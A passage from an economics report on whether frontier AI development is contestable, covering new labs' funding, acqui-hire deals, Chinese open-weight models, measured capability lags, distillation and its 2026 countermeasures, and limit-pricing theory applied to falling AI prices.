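| | November 2026 | $1 billion | – | |
| Discovery Loop | December 2026 | $1.2 billion | – | Early results, to a few companies |

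The completed rounds add up to about $13.6 billion. That total includes $3 billion for Safe Superintelligence, but PitchBook counts $7 billion before Nvidia's investment, so the true total is probably higher. Even with PitchBook's figure, the five labs together have raised little more than a third of the $50 billion that OpenAI has committed to computing for 2026.

### How many reached the frontier

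None of the five has released a frontier model. Thinking Machines Lab, led by former OpenAI technology chief Mira Murati, has come closest. In July 2026, about 17 months after its founding, it released Inkling, a model trained on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. The company acknowledged in *Inkling* (2026) that stronger models were available, both open and closed. 董 reports that Inkling's design drew on the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and that its later training used data from another Chinese model, Kimi K2.5.

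xAI took the same 17 months to go from its founding to the top three in 2024, but by then it had raised more than $6 billion. It also had Elon Musk, who could finance a very large data centre and have it built within months. Anthropic took longer. Former OpenAI staff founded it in 2021, and its Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 on a popular leaderboard in March 2024, about three years later. Investors had put in or promised more than $7 billion by then, most of it from Amazon and Google.

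Repeating either feat would cost much more now. If the cost of developing a state-of-the-art model has kept growing about 3.5-fold a year, it has risen about twelvefold in two years. At the rate Anthropic was spending on research computing in the first half of 2026, Discovery Loop's $1.2 billion would last about three weeks. OpenAI reportedly raised $11 billion in a single round in November (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*).

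New labs hope to build models with fewer resources. Flapping Airplanes is looking for ways to train models with less data and computing. At Mirendil, one researcher working with AI agents used less than $10 million of computing to train a competitive coding model from scratch in 3.5 months, a job that would have taken a whole team a few years ago.

AI agents reduce the labour needed for entry more than they reduce the computing power needed. Even replacing all of a lab's research staff would cut the cost of developing a model by no more than about half. A competitive coding model also falls far short of a frontier model, and the leading labs have agents too, with far more chips to run them on. Agents may help new labs more by reducing their dependence on a few experienced people, whom an incumbent could hire away.

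### Firms that already have chips or customers

Large technology companies are less constrained by money because they can cover years of losses with money from their other businesses. They also already have data centres and customers. These advantages do not guarantee a good model. Google had all of them and much of the underlying science when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, yet it took about 20 months to reach first place on the leaderboard that Claude had led.

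Meta had one of the world's largest collections of AI chips when its Llama 4 models disappointed users in April 2025. In response, it spent $14.3 billion on 49% of the data company Scale AI, hired Scale's chief executive to lead its AI work, and offered some researchers pay packages reportedly worth more than $100 million.

A contract can keep out a company that has everything else it needs to enter the market. Microsoft was perhaps the best-equipped potential entrant in the world, but until October 2025 its agreement with OpenAI, the leader, barred it from pursuing artificial general intelligence on its own.

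Customers can also supply themselves, as the utilities did when they built track to reach a second railway. Airbnb runs its own versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American servers, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The models help handle about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day and summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. Airbnb has paid Alibaba nothing for them. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor and once mainly bought other companies' models, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5.

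These firms have not entered frontier AI and probably don't want to. But a customer that can run an adequate model itself doesn't have to pay whatever the leader asks, at least for routine work.

### How entrants disappear

Because researchers are free to change jobs, an incumbent can hire back those who leave. Daniel Gross, a co-founder of Safe Superintelligence, left in June 2025 and joined Meta, which had reportedly tried to buy the company. Thinking Machines Lab has lost a third of its team, according to Стаценко, and some of its founders now work for competitors. It still released a model and more than tripled its prospective valuation, so a lab can survive losing founders, though the loss slows it down.

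In a licence-and-hire deal, a large company pays a start-up for a licence to its technology and hires its founders and most of its researchers. Much of the fee goes to the start-up's investors. The start-up still exists, but it no longer has the people to compete. Because the buyer acquires no shares, it may avoid the advance notice that American law requires for large mergers.

Inflection AI is the clearest case of a potential frontier developer that disappeared because a larger company hired its team. It raised $1.3 billion in June 2023, and on 7 March 2024 it released a model that it said nearly matched GPT-4. Twelve days later, Microsoft announced that it had hired two of Inflection's founders, and most of the staff followed. Microsoft reportedly paid about $650 million. Britain's competition authority decided that the deal counted as a merger but let it stand, mainly because Inflection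 had been a weak competitor. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept in June 2024, and in August Google paid a reported $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and rehire its founders.

Deals like these remove one entrant but may attract others. The economist Eric Rasmusen showed in 1988 that a firm may enter a market it could never profitably stay in, because it expects the incumbent to buy it out. A dominant developer that bought every promising challenger could therefore keep facing new ones. In the opening illustration, the developer earned $3 billion a year in rent. One deal a year the size of Character.AI's would use up 90% of that rent without lowering prices.

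New labs also depend on companies that might not want them to succeed. Alphabet or one of its funds has invested in four of the five labs in the table, all except Thinking Machines Lab. Before the Nvidia deal, Safe Superintelligence relied mainly on Google's chips. If Google became the dominant developer, it could see how much computing some of its most likely challengers were using and could refuse to supply more. Airlines raised fares when the potential entrant was an alliance partner, and a dominant AI developer might similarly feel little competitive pressure from a start-up it partly owned.

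Nvidia has better reasons to help entrants. It sells chips to almost everyone, and a single dominant buyer could bargain down its prices. Its investment in Safe Superintelligence should let that company increase its computing tenfold in a year (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). Thinking Machines Lab plans to use at least a gigawatt of Nvidia systems, starting in early 2027 (Thinking Machines Lab, 2026). A typical data centre of that size costs $38 billion, so even a $5 billion funding round would leave someone else to pay for most of it. Nvidia was also expected to supply about half of that round (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*).

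Computing power may become easier to rent. In early December 2026, sellers were getting rid of surplus servers and chip rents were falling, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*.

### Political limits on Chinese developers

Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu already have strong models and many American users. American export controls limit their access to advanced chips, and politics could now limit their access to customers as well.

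In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Their report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) compares these models with Huawei and ZTE telecoms equipment. Small American carriers kept buying that equipment after a 2012 security warning because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it.

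The chairmen want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American alternatives. A bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones was already advancing in September, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). These measures would not stop Airbnb from running Qwen. A broader ban would be hard to enforce, because anyone can download a model, adapt it and rename it. It could also hurt American entrants that build on Chinese work, as Inkling drew on DeepSeek and Kimi.

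The supply might also shrink from the Chinese side. The chairmen note that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Customers could keep the weights they had already downloaded, but these would put less pressure on the leader as its own models improved.

As long as their models remain available abroad, Chinese developers would be unusually hard to deter with the kind of price war Stiglitz described. According to the chairmen, the leading developers are already making heavy losses with support from state funds and subsidised computing, so the prospect of further losses may not deter them.

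### Which entrants a leader would fear

Chinese developers, and the customers and cloud companies that run their models, would put the earliest pressure on a dominant developer's prices. Their models already exist, so customers could move routine work to them within months. DoorDash estimates that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system would take six months. Switching from the dominant developer's model to an open one might take about as long in the hardest cases.

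The leader's newest models would be safer from new entrants. Google, xAI and Anthropic took between 17 months and three years to reach the frontier, when doing so cost much less and no developer was dominant. A large technology company could probably still do it in about two years if it hired the right people, but its chip orders and recruitment would give the leader some warning.

A typical new lab has too little money to be much of a threat on that timescale unless it finds a much better method. Safe Superintelligence keeps its research secret, so if it made such a discovery, the leader might learn of it only when the model came out. But the leader could buy many small labs, or hire away their staff, before they got that far. This would be much harder to do with a company the size of Google or a developer backed by the Chinese state.

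## How long does a lead in frontier AI last?

A capability lag is the time between the leader reaching a level of capability and a follower matching it. Analysts measure it as the time between the leader's first release of a model with at least the same score as the follower's model and the release of the follower's model. The score usually comes from an index that combines many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks.

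Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated how far Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Kimi scored 337 on an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, a level Claude had reached at the start of September 2026. Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, so Kimi was 64 days behind. By 3 December it was 93 days behind. Neither model's score had changed, but no better open-weight model had appeared in the meantime.

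A lag grows by one day every day and drops when a follower releases something better. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro about 100 days after those of its predecessor, Kimi K3. If the next model takes another 100 days and no better open model appears in the meantime, the lag will rise from 64 days to 164 and average 114. A lag measured on release day is therefore much shorter than the average, which is a better guide to customers' alternatives because they can switch suppliers on any day.

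### How the estimates compare

Most published estimates compare open-weight models with the best closed ones, whose weights the developer keeps private. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several. Epoch AI mainly uses its own Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tests Chinese models on benchmarks it chose itself. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks.

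| Source and date | Follower | Index | Method | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open-weight models | ECI | Average time to reach each closed score; statistical ties count | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | Chinese models | ECI | Daily average since 2023; scores within 1 point count as equal | 7 months (range 4–14) |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 | CAISI's benchmarks, some not public | Release date of a US model with similar capability | About 8 months |
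| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight models | ECI | Daily average, January to May; statistical ties count | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 | AISI's cyber tests | Release date of a closed model with similar results | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber version of ECI | Date when closed models had the same score | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | First closed model with at least the same score | 64 days at release, 93 on 3 December |

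The estimated lag between closed and open models depends heavily on how catching up is defined. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated a lag of four months, counting an open model as having caught up unless the closed model was significantly better. Requiring the open model to score higher would have raised the estimate to six months. Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate was three months, but the increase since then is weak evidence that leads are lengthening, because the October estimate had a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months.

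Two indexes can also give different results for the same model. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind on Raschka's measure when it was released in July 2024, but Epoch AI rated it level with the best closed model of the time.

Closed developers are about as close to one another. In scores Epoch AI published in May 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 came out 56 days after Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached its level. Meta's Muse Spark was 62 days behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Google led for only 14 days before OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro. The scores have margins of error of several points, so the exact day counts mean little, but no company was far ahead for long.

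### Why the same model can be level and six months behind

In July 2026, how far Kimi K3 was from the frontier depended on the measure. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), it beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI in a test of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the frontier at cyberattacks. On Raschka's index, it was 95 days behind when its weights came out. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, estimated that it was at least four months behind, with a median guess of six.

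Developers can also train their models to do well on public tests. DeepSeek's own results put DeepSeek V4 level with American models that were about two months old, while CAISI found it similar to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. V4 scored 97% on one competition mathematics test, close to GPT-5.5's 100%. On a private test of moving software from one programming language to another, it scored 44%, compared with 78% for GPT-5.5.

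That contrast is not all due to training for the test. When two models both score near 100%, the test is too easy to show how far apart they are. CAISI allows for this by estimating a capability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. The model's chance of solving the task is then

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

DeepSeek V4 scored about 800 on CAISI's rescaled version of θ, and GPT-5.5 scored about 1,260. This gap means that GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance of solving a task that DeepSeek V4 had a 50% chance of solving.

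Other open models, like DeepSeek's, lag further behind on private tests than on public ones. Across 17 benchmarks, the best open models in 2026 were roughly four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Part of the gap may come from how researchers run private tests. They often use outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and a badly configured host can make an open model perform worse.

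CAISI's estimates of China's lag vary by model and by task, so its figure for DeepSeek V4 is not a fixed measure of that lag. In July, CAISI judged another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, similar to a six-month-old American model overall and to a four-month-old one at cyberattacks.

All these estimates leave out models that a developer has finished but not released. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) report in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it. They assume that Anthropic's Mythos model finished training in mid-February 2026, which would be 114 days before the company released Fable. If the leader holds models back for longer than its followers do, its real lead is longer than the measured one. Customers can't buy an unreleased model, but the leader can use it in its own research.

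### When the frontier moves faster

A follower's lag in months depends on how far behind it is and how quickly the leader covered that distance. On Raschka's index, closed models rose from 323 points in early June 2026 to 337 at the start of September and 368 by 3 December, gaining roughly 14 points in the first three months and 31 in the next three. Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed by 31 points in December, which was a lag of about three months. At the summer's pace, the same gap would have been a lag of more than six months.

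A shorter lag does not necessarily make a follower's model a closer substitute for the leader's. Mowshowitz made this point about Kimi K3, which was fewer months behind than earlier open models, writing that "the months are denser now".

Cloutier and colleagues divided the history of language models into three eras and measured how long open models took to match the first closed model of each. An open model took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. In the current era of agents, an open model took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time halves with each era.

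Three eras are a small sample, and the choice of starting model matters, since matching GPT-5.2 took six months. The leaders, OpenAI and Anthropic, were also releasing models faster, with one every 51 days on average in the agent era, compared with every 120 days in the reasoning era. In the time an open model took to catch up, the leaders could release about two models in the reasoning era and about three in the agent era, so the followers had not gained on them as measured in releases.

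### What keeps lags short

Followers have far less computing power than the leaders. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) combined. Followers partly make up for this by learning from what the leaders have done.

Published research helps followers catch up, and so does knowing that something is possible. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several laboratories built reasoning models within months of o1. Researchers who change employers also take unpublished methods with them. But leaders hire from their followers and read their papers too, so Epoch AI doubts that copying ideas can make up for a tenfold difference in computing power.

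Distillation mainly helps followers. A follower sends the leader's model many requests and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The resulting model can come close to the leader's on one benchmark while remaining well behind on another. DeepSeek, for example, used its reasoning model R1 to train smaller versions of Alibaba's Qwen. A version with 7 billion parameters scored 92.8% on a mathematics test, close to R1's 97.3%, but only 49.1% on graduate-level science questions, compared with R1's 71.5%.

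Distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, does not take much data. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from the exchanges with Claude that Anthropic complained about. Epoch AI also guesses that distillation can cut the computing power needed several-fold, though probably not tenfold. A follower must still train its model by trial and error to make it reason well across many kinds of task.

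The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may also partly explain Kimi K3's uneven results. If a leader's model refuses to write cyberattacks, a follower that trains on its outputs has fewer examples of them to learn from.

Followers do their own development work as well as copying. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came out 64 days after Fable 5.1, the model it matched. Epoch AI gives three months as a plausible length for a training run, so Moonshot had probably done much of the work before it could see Fable 5.1. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) argues that the simplest explanation for Z.ai's strong models is that Z.ai, which published its first GLM model in 2021, is very good at making them.

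### The 2026 measures against distillation

Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic introduced new defences in October 2026. One stops users from altering earlier parts of a conversation, which makes it harder to extract the model's reasoning. OpenAI has tightened its defences too.

The US government has done less about distillation itself. By mid-October it had not added any Chinese developers over accusations of distillation to the Entity List, which restricts what American firms may supply to listed organisations. In *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, Hansen (2026) urges the government to add them and Congress to pass the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, partly because a longer lead would give American developers more time for safety.

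In November the government instead restricted Chinese developers' access to computing power, through a rule on renting American chips remotely from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, BIS (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, including data centres outside China.

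The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reported that both kinds of restriction were delaying Z.ai's GLM-5.5, among other models. The restrictions arrived within weeks of each other, so it is hard to tell how much of the delay each caused.

Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Six extra months between releases would add three months to its average lag behind the frontier, even if each new model were as close to the frontier at release as before.

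### Could AI research assistants make a lead last?

A leader might pull further ahead of its followers if its models sped up its research. Korinek and Vipra described how this advantage could compound, but it compounds only if followers can't speed up their own research as much.

Suppose a leader and a follower each improve by one point a month, and the follower is four points, or four months, behind. AI then doubles the leader's speed. If the follower doesn't speed up, after a year it will be 16 points, or eight months, behind, and the lag will keep growing. If the follower also doubles its speed, it will still be four points behind, but the lag will shrink to two months.

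There is good evidence that AI progress has accelerated at Anthropic. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November, the evaluator METR estimated from internal data that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR thought AI's help with research was probably the main reason. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

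Google DeepMind has been less consistent. In October it reported no significant acceleration in its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its senior executives, said that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. The October report relied on an internal index of capability that had risen steadily, which is stronger evidence than a general remark in an interview. The situation may also have changed between the two statements.

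Followers seem to have kept up so far. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out in July, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November. This fits the case in which both sides speed up, and followers can use AI agents in their own research. But two releases from one company are weak evidence, and Amazon's open-weight model Ergo was 175 days behind in December.

The leaders can also use their newest models before anyone else and have more chips to run them on, advantages that followers can't easily copy. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought the benefit to the leaders' research was "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", but expected that to change within a few years.

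### What a short lag means for contestability

When the lag is short, followers can build a model as good as one the leader sold a few months ago, but they may still be unable to take the leader's customers. Cloutier and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis found that Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on their own set of benchmarks. They still preferred Fable for their daily work, partly because Anthropic had built better tools around it.

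A developer can also win customers when its models trail the leader's. On Epoch AI's scores, Claude Opus 4.5 came out 109 days after GPT-5 had reached the same level. Yet Cloutier and colleagues report that most experts think the era of agents began with Opus 4.5, because it was so reliable.

Open models put the most pressure on the leader's prices for routine work. A company looking for flaws in its software before attackers find them has more reason to pay for the latest model, even if open models are only four months behind.

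A dominant developer would probably keep its lead longer than today's leaders do. A company that withholds its best model today risks losing customers to a rival with one nearly as good. A dominant developer would face less of that risk, so it could delay releases, sell only to selected customers and publish less research. Followers would then have fewer outputs to distil and fewer methods to copy. The leader would lose some sales this way, and other developers would still learn that a new capability was possible once the leader sold it to anyone.

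## Do leading developers set prices to keep rivals out?

AI prices have fallen quickly, and a leading developer that wanted to discourage newcomers would have reason to keep its prices low. Economists call the highest price that still makes entry unattractive the limit price. They have argued for decades about whether firms charge it, because an incumbent that can change its price at any time seems to lose nothing by charging more until a rival enters.

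### The classic limit price

Joe Bain formalised the idea in 1949, and Paolo Sylos-Labini developed it in a 1956 book on oligopoly. Franco Modigliani combined their work in a 1958 review. In their model, an outsider expects the incumbent to keep selling the same quantity after entry.

Suppose demand is P = 100 − Q, each unit costs 50 to supply, and entering the market costs 49, which an entrant can't recover. A monopolist facing no threat of entry would charge 75, sell 25 units and earn 625. If the incumbent sells q units and an entrant adds x, the price is 100 − q − x and the entrant earns (50 − q − x)x before the cost of entry. It earns the most, (50 − q)²/4, by selling (50 − q)/2 units. That amount falls to 49 when q = 50 − 2 × 7 = 36. An incumbent that sells 36 units, at a price of 64 if no one enters, therefore leaves an entrant with no profit.

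The incumbent earns 504 at this price, only 19% less than a monopolist facing no threat. In a contestable market, every firm would pay the 49 as a fixed cost but could recover it on leaving. The price would then be 51, and the incumbent would make no profit. So a dominant developer that charged a limit price could still have plenty of money for unrewarded safety work.

With these numbers, the limit price is 50 plus twice the square root of the entry cost. Whether the incumbent should charge the limit price also depends on the entry cost.

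| Cost of entry | Limit price | Most profitable choice for the incumbent |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 56 | Let the entrant in |
| 49 | 64 | Charge the limit price |
| 100 | 70 | Charge the limit price |
| 169 | 76 | Charge the monopoly price of 75, since nobody will enter anyway |

In *Potential Competition, Limit Pricing, and Price Elevation from Exclusionary Conduct*, Hall describes the same three outcomes and infers that if a market has only one large seller, keeping rivals out must be worthwhile for that seller. Either the threat of entry is holding its price down, or entry is so unattractive that the threat makes no difference.

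### A low price today commits nobody tomorrow

James Friedman pointed out in 1979 that an incumbent that sets a low price before entry does not have to keep it low afterwards. Suppose the outsider in the example enters anyway and sells 7 units. If the incumbent kept selling 36, the price would drop to 57 and the incumbent would earn 252. It would earn 462 if it cut its sales to 21.5 units.

An outsider can work this out, so it has no reason to expect the incumbent to keep selling 36 units. If the outsider expects Cournot competition, it will anticipate a price of 66.7 and earnings of 278, well above the entry cost of 49, and will enter whether the incumbent has been charging 64 or 75. If it expects a price war, as in Stiglitz's model, it will stay out in both cases. So the incumbent may as well charge 75 until somebody enters.

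Hall answers that a low price can deter entry if it has a lasting effect. It might accompany extra capacity, the subject of the next section, or win customers who would later find it costly to switch. An entrant would then have to offer those customers a discount or a better product.

Hall and two colleagues estimated that Microsoft would have charged $354 for Windows and Office together if there had been no threat of entry. The actual price in 2002 was $143. Hall attributes the difference to the danger that a large company would spend many billions of dollars on a rival to both products.

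If Hall is right, the threat from a firm that never entered lowered Microsoft's price by 60%. But the method attributes to potential entry any price restraint that the model can't otherwise explain, such as restraint meant to discourage piracy. Microsoft's future revenue in the model is also worth only slightly more if it keeps the rival out ($153 billion) than if it lets the rival in ($148 billion), so a small error could reverse the result.

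### Low prices as a signal

*Limit Pricing and Entry under Incomplete Information* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) shows that a low price can also deter entry when outsiders don't know the incumbent's costs. They may take the low price as evidence that the incumbent has low costs and would be hard to compete with.

Suppose the incumbent's unit cost is either 50 or 20, and the outsider learns which only after entering. The outsider's own unit cost is 50, and entry still costs 49. Under Cournot competition, the outsider would earn 278 against a high-cost incumbent but only 44 against a low-cost one, too little to cover the cost of entry. A low-cost incumbent therefore wants outsiders to know its costs.

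The low-cost incumbent can't prove its costs are low by charging its ordinary monopoly price of 60, because a high-cost incumbent could also charge 60 for a year, giving up 225 in profit to protect 347 the following year. But at a price of about 56.3, a high-cost incumbent would lose more from imitation than it gained. So the low-cost incumbent charges 56.3, which costs it only 14, and avoids competition that would have cost it 256. A high-cost incumbent charges 75 and accepts that a rival will enter.

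In this example, the low price proves that the incumbent's costs are low, so the outsider enters exactly when it would have with full information. In other cases, the incumbent can deceive outsiders. If they thought there was less than about a 2% chance that the incumbent had high costs, a high-cost incumbent could charge 60 and deter entry. Roberts and Milgrom showed that when outsiders can't see the incumbent's costs, entry can be less likely, equally likely or more likely overall than with full information.

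In the model that Sweeting and colleagues fitted to airlines' fare cuts before Southwest arrived, an incumbent uses low fares to signal that its costs are low. Outsiders would learn less from such a signal in AI, because anyone who runs an open-weight model learns what it costs to serve. But a dominant developer might have secret methods that made its newest model unusually cheap to run, and it could signal this with a low price.

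The signalling explanation is weaker still because the present market has several leaders. *Oligopoly Limit Pricing* (Bagwell and Ramey, 1991) models incumbents that all know their industry's costs and an entrant that sees only their prices. The incumbents can't coordinate to mislead the entrant, and in the outcome Bagwell and Ramey favour, they don't distort their prices at all. Signalling is therefore more plausible for a future monopolist than for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google today.

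### Letting rivals in slowly

An incumbent can slow entry without preventing it entirely. Darius Gaskins (1971) modelled a dominant firm whose rivals enter gradually, and faster the further its price is above the limit price. The firm's best plan is to start with a high price and lower it as rivals enter. When the price reaches the limit price, entry stops, and the rivals already in the market stay.

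Berck and Perloff (1987), in *The Dynamic Annihilation of a Rational Competitive Fringe*, objected that Gaskins's entrants look only at current profits and ignore the coming fall in price. In their version, entrants foresee the whole price path. The dominant firm eventually charges less than its rivals' costs, though never less than its own, until the last rival leaves. It then raises its price to the limit price. In one numerical example, Gaskins's market ends up with 50 small rivals, whereas with foresight the number never exceeds 21 and eventually falls to zero.

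This version requires a dominant firm that has lower costs than its rivals and can commit in advance to a path of prices. Friedman's objection gives good reason to doubt that a firm can make that commitment. Gaskins's pattern is easier to recognise in AI, where a new capability starts expensive and becomes cheaper as followers match it. But ordinary competition would produce the same pattern even if the leader were not trying to deter entry.

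### Drug makers before their patents expire

Ellison and Ellison (2011) looked for entry deterrence among 63 drugs that lost US patent protection between 1986 and 1992. Patent expiry is useful for studying this because the incumbent knows in advance when entry will become legal.

They sorted the drugs into five groups by revenue. Within three years of expiry, none of the drugs in the lowest group had faced generic competitors, compared with 43% in the second-lowest group and at least 80% in each of the others. Deterrence would be unnecessary in the smallest markets and would probably fail in the large ones. So if companies were trying to deter entry, they should have behaved unusually in the second-lowest group.

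Advertising showed some sign of this. Sales visits to doctors can also help generic makers, because a pharmacist may fill the prescription with a generic copy. A company can therefore make its market less attractive to entrants by advertising less. Relative to revenue, companies in the second group spent less than a third as much time on such visits as those in any other group. The pattern was significant at the 5% level in one statistical test but not in another.

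Ellison and Ellison found no significant evidence that incumbents set prices to deter entry. In the year before expiry, 58% of the drugs in the second group had a higher drugstore price than in the previous two years, compared with 54% to 92% in the other groups. The sample was small, so they could have missed a moderate effect. People in the industry also told them that generic firms knew the incumbents' prices and revenues, which left those firms little to learn from a low price.

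### How far AI prices have fallen

The OECD's price index for language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, or by about half each year. The index adjusts for quality, so it tracks the price of a given level of performance. Prices fell sharply for every type of use, including coding and agents.

Other researchers have found similar or larger price falls. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) estimates that prices halved every 1.10 years for cheap models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones. Du also estimates that token prices fell about 600-fold in total over 2020–2026. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, in a later version of *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, say that the price of intelligence has fallen roughly a thousandfold.

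Customers' bills have not fallen to match. Average prices weighted by use have stayed fairly flat, according to Bay Area Science's *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, a talk abstract on the same research. We would expect this if customers keep moving to better models as they become available. The OECD adds that agents use many more tokens per task, so the real cost of using AI may be rising even as each token gets cheaper.

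Closed models also still sell at a premium. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that open-source models cost 90% less than closed ones of the same intelligence. Most of its data came from OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, and from Microsoft's cloud. An earlier paper, *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025), found that many apps on OpenRouter use several models at once, and that differences between models may give their developers some power over price. Many buyers on OpenRouter can easily try an alternative, so the premium probably reflects more than the trouble of switching.

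List prices in October 2026 show a smaller premium for top models. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Moonshot launched the model at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. OpenAI charged the same for GPT-6.1 Sol, while Anthropic charged twice as much for Claude Opus 5.5. Opus scored 58 on an Artificial Analysis index and Kimi scored 55. Moonshot had not yet published Kimi's weights, so no other company could undercut it by running the same model.

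### What the margins suggest

Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026. Its revenue was about $17 billion, judging from the computing costs it disclosed, so the loss was about 3% of revenue.

Anthropic could run an operating loss and still sell its answers for more than they cost to produce. In the first half of 2026, it spent four times as much on research computing as on computing to serve customers. If the split was the same in the third quarter, when computing and infrastructure took 58 cents of each dollar of revenue, serving customers took about 12 cents. On that rough estimate, Anthropic charged about eight times what the computing behind its answers cost.

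To look for limit pricing, Hall first asks what a seller would charge if it did not fear entry. In the simplest case, the answer depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. The seller's most profitable margin, as a share of its price, is one divided by the elasticity. Demirer and colleagues estimate short-run elasticities just above one. At an elasticity of 1.1, the most profitable margin would be 91%, so the seller would charge eleven times its unit cost. At 1.5, it would charge three times its unit cost.

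Anthropic's estimated price lies between these figures, so it is not clear evidence that Anthropic is holding its price down. The comparison is crude. Demirer and colleagues call their estimates preliminary, and customers who would not leave within weeks might leave within a year. Anthropic's figure is also an average across many products. Some AI subscriptions sell below cost, so a developer could charge subscribers little and API customers a lot.

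### Five explanations for a low price

Low prices alone can't show that a developer is trying to deter entry. The table lists five explanations and the evidence that would favour each.

| Explanation | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Falling costs | Prices fall in step with the cost of serving customers, including at companies with no monopoly to protect |
| Actual competition | Developers cut prices when a rival releases a comparable model, mainly on the products it matches |
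| Subsidy to win users | Developers sell below cost where customers form habits or store data, then raise prices later |
| Limit pricing | A leader cuts prices when an outsider starts preparing to enter, and raises them if the outsider gives up |
| Predation | A leader charges less than its own running costs until a particular rival leaves, then raises its price |

Falling costs, such as OpenAI's 92% saving after GPT-4, probably explain much of the long decline in prices. Companies that host open-weight models are a useful comparison. Anyone with rented chips can sell the same model, so these companies have no monopoly to defend, and a fall in their prices is more likely to reflect costs and competition than an attempt to keep rivals out.

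Competition from existing rivals is also important, and its best-known test is what happened after DeepSeek released R1. The cheap subscriptions are consistent with developers subsidizing them. Whether the subsidy is profitable depends on how many subscribers stay when prices rise.

Predation can deter potential entrants as well as remove actual ones. *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) showed that an incumbent facing a series of possible entrants may rationally fight the early ones at a loss, because the reputation it gains keeps others away. Anthropic's losses are poor evidence of predation because they include heavy spending on research.

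Limit pricing fits the present market worst. Dozens of developers already sell language models, and if one leader cut its prices to discourage newcomers, the other leaders would benefit without sharing the cost. Closed models also cost about ten times as much as comparable open ones, and a leader determined to keep out cheaper rivals would have narrowed that gap.

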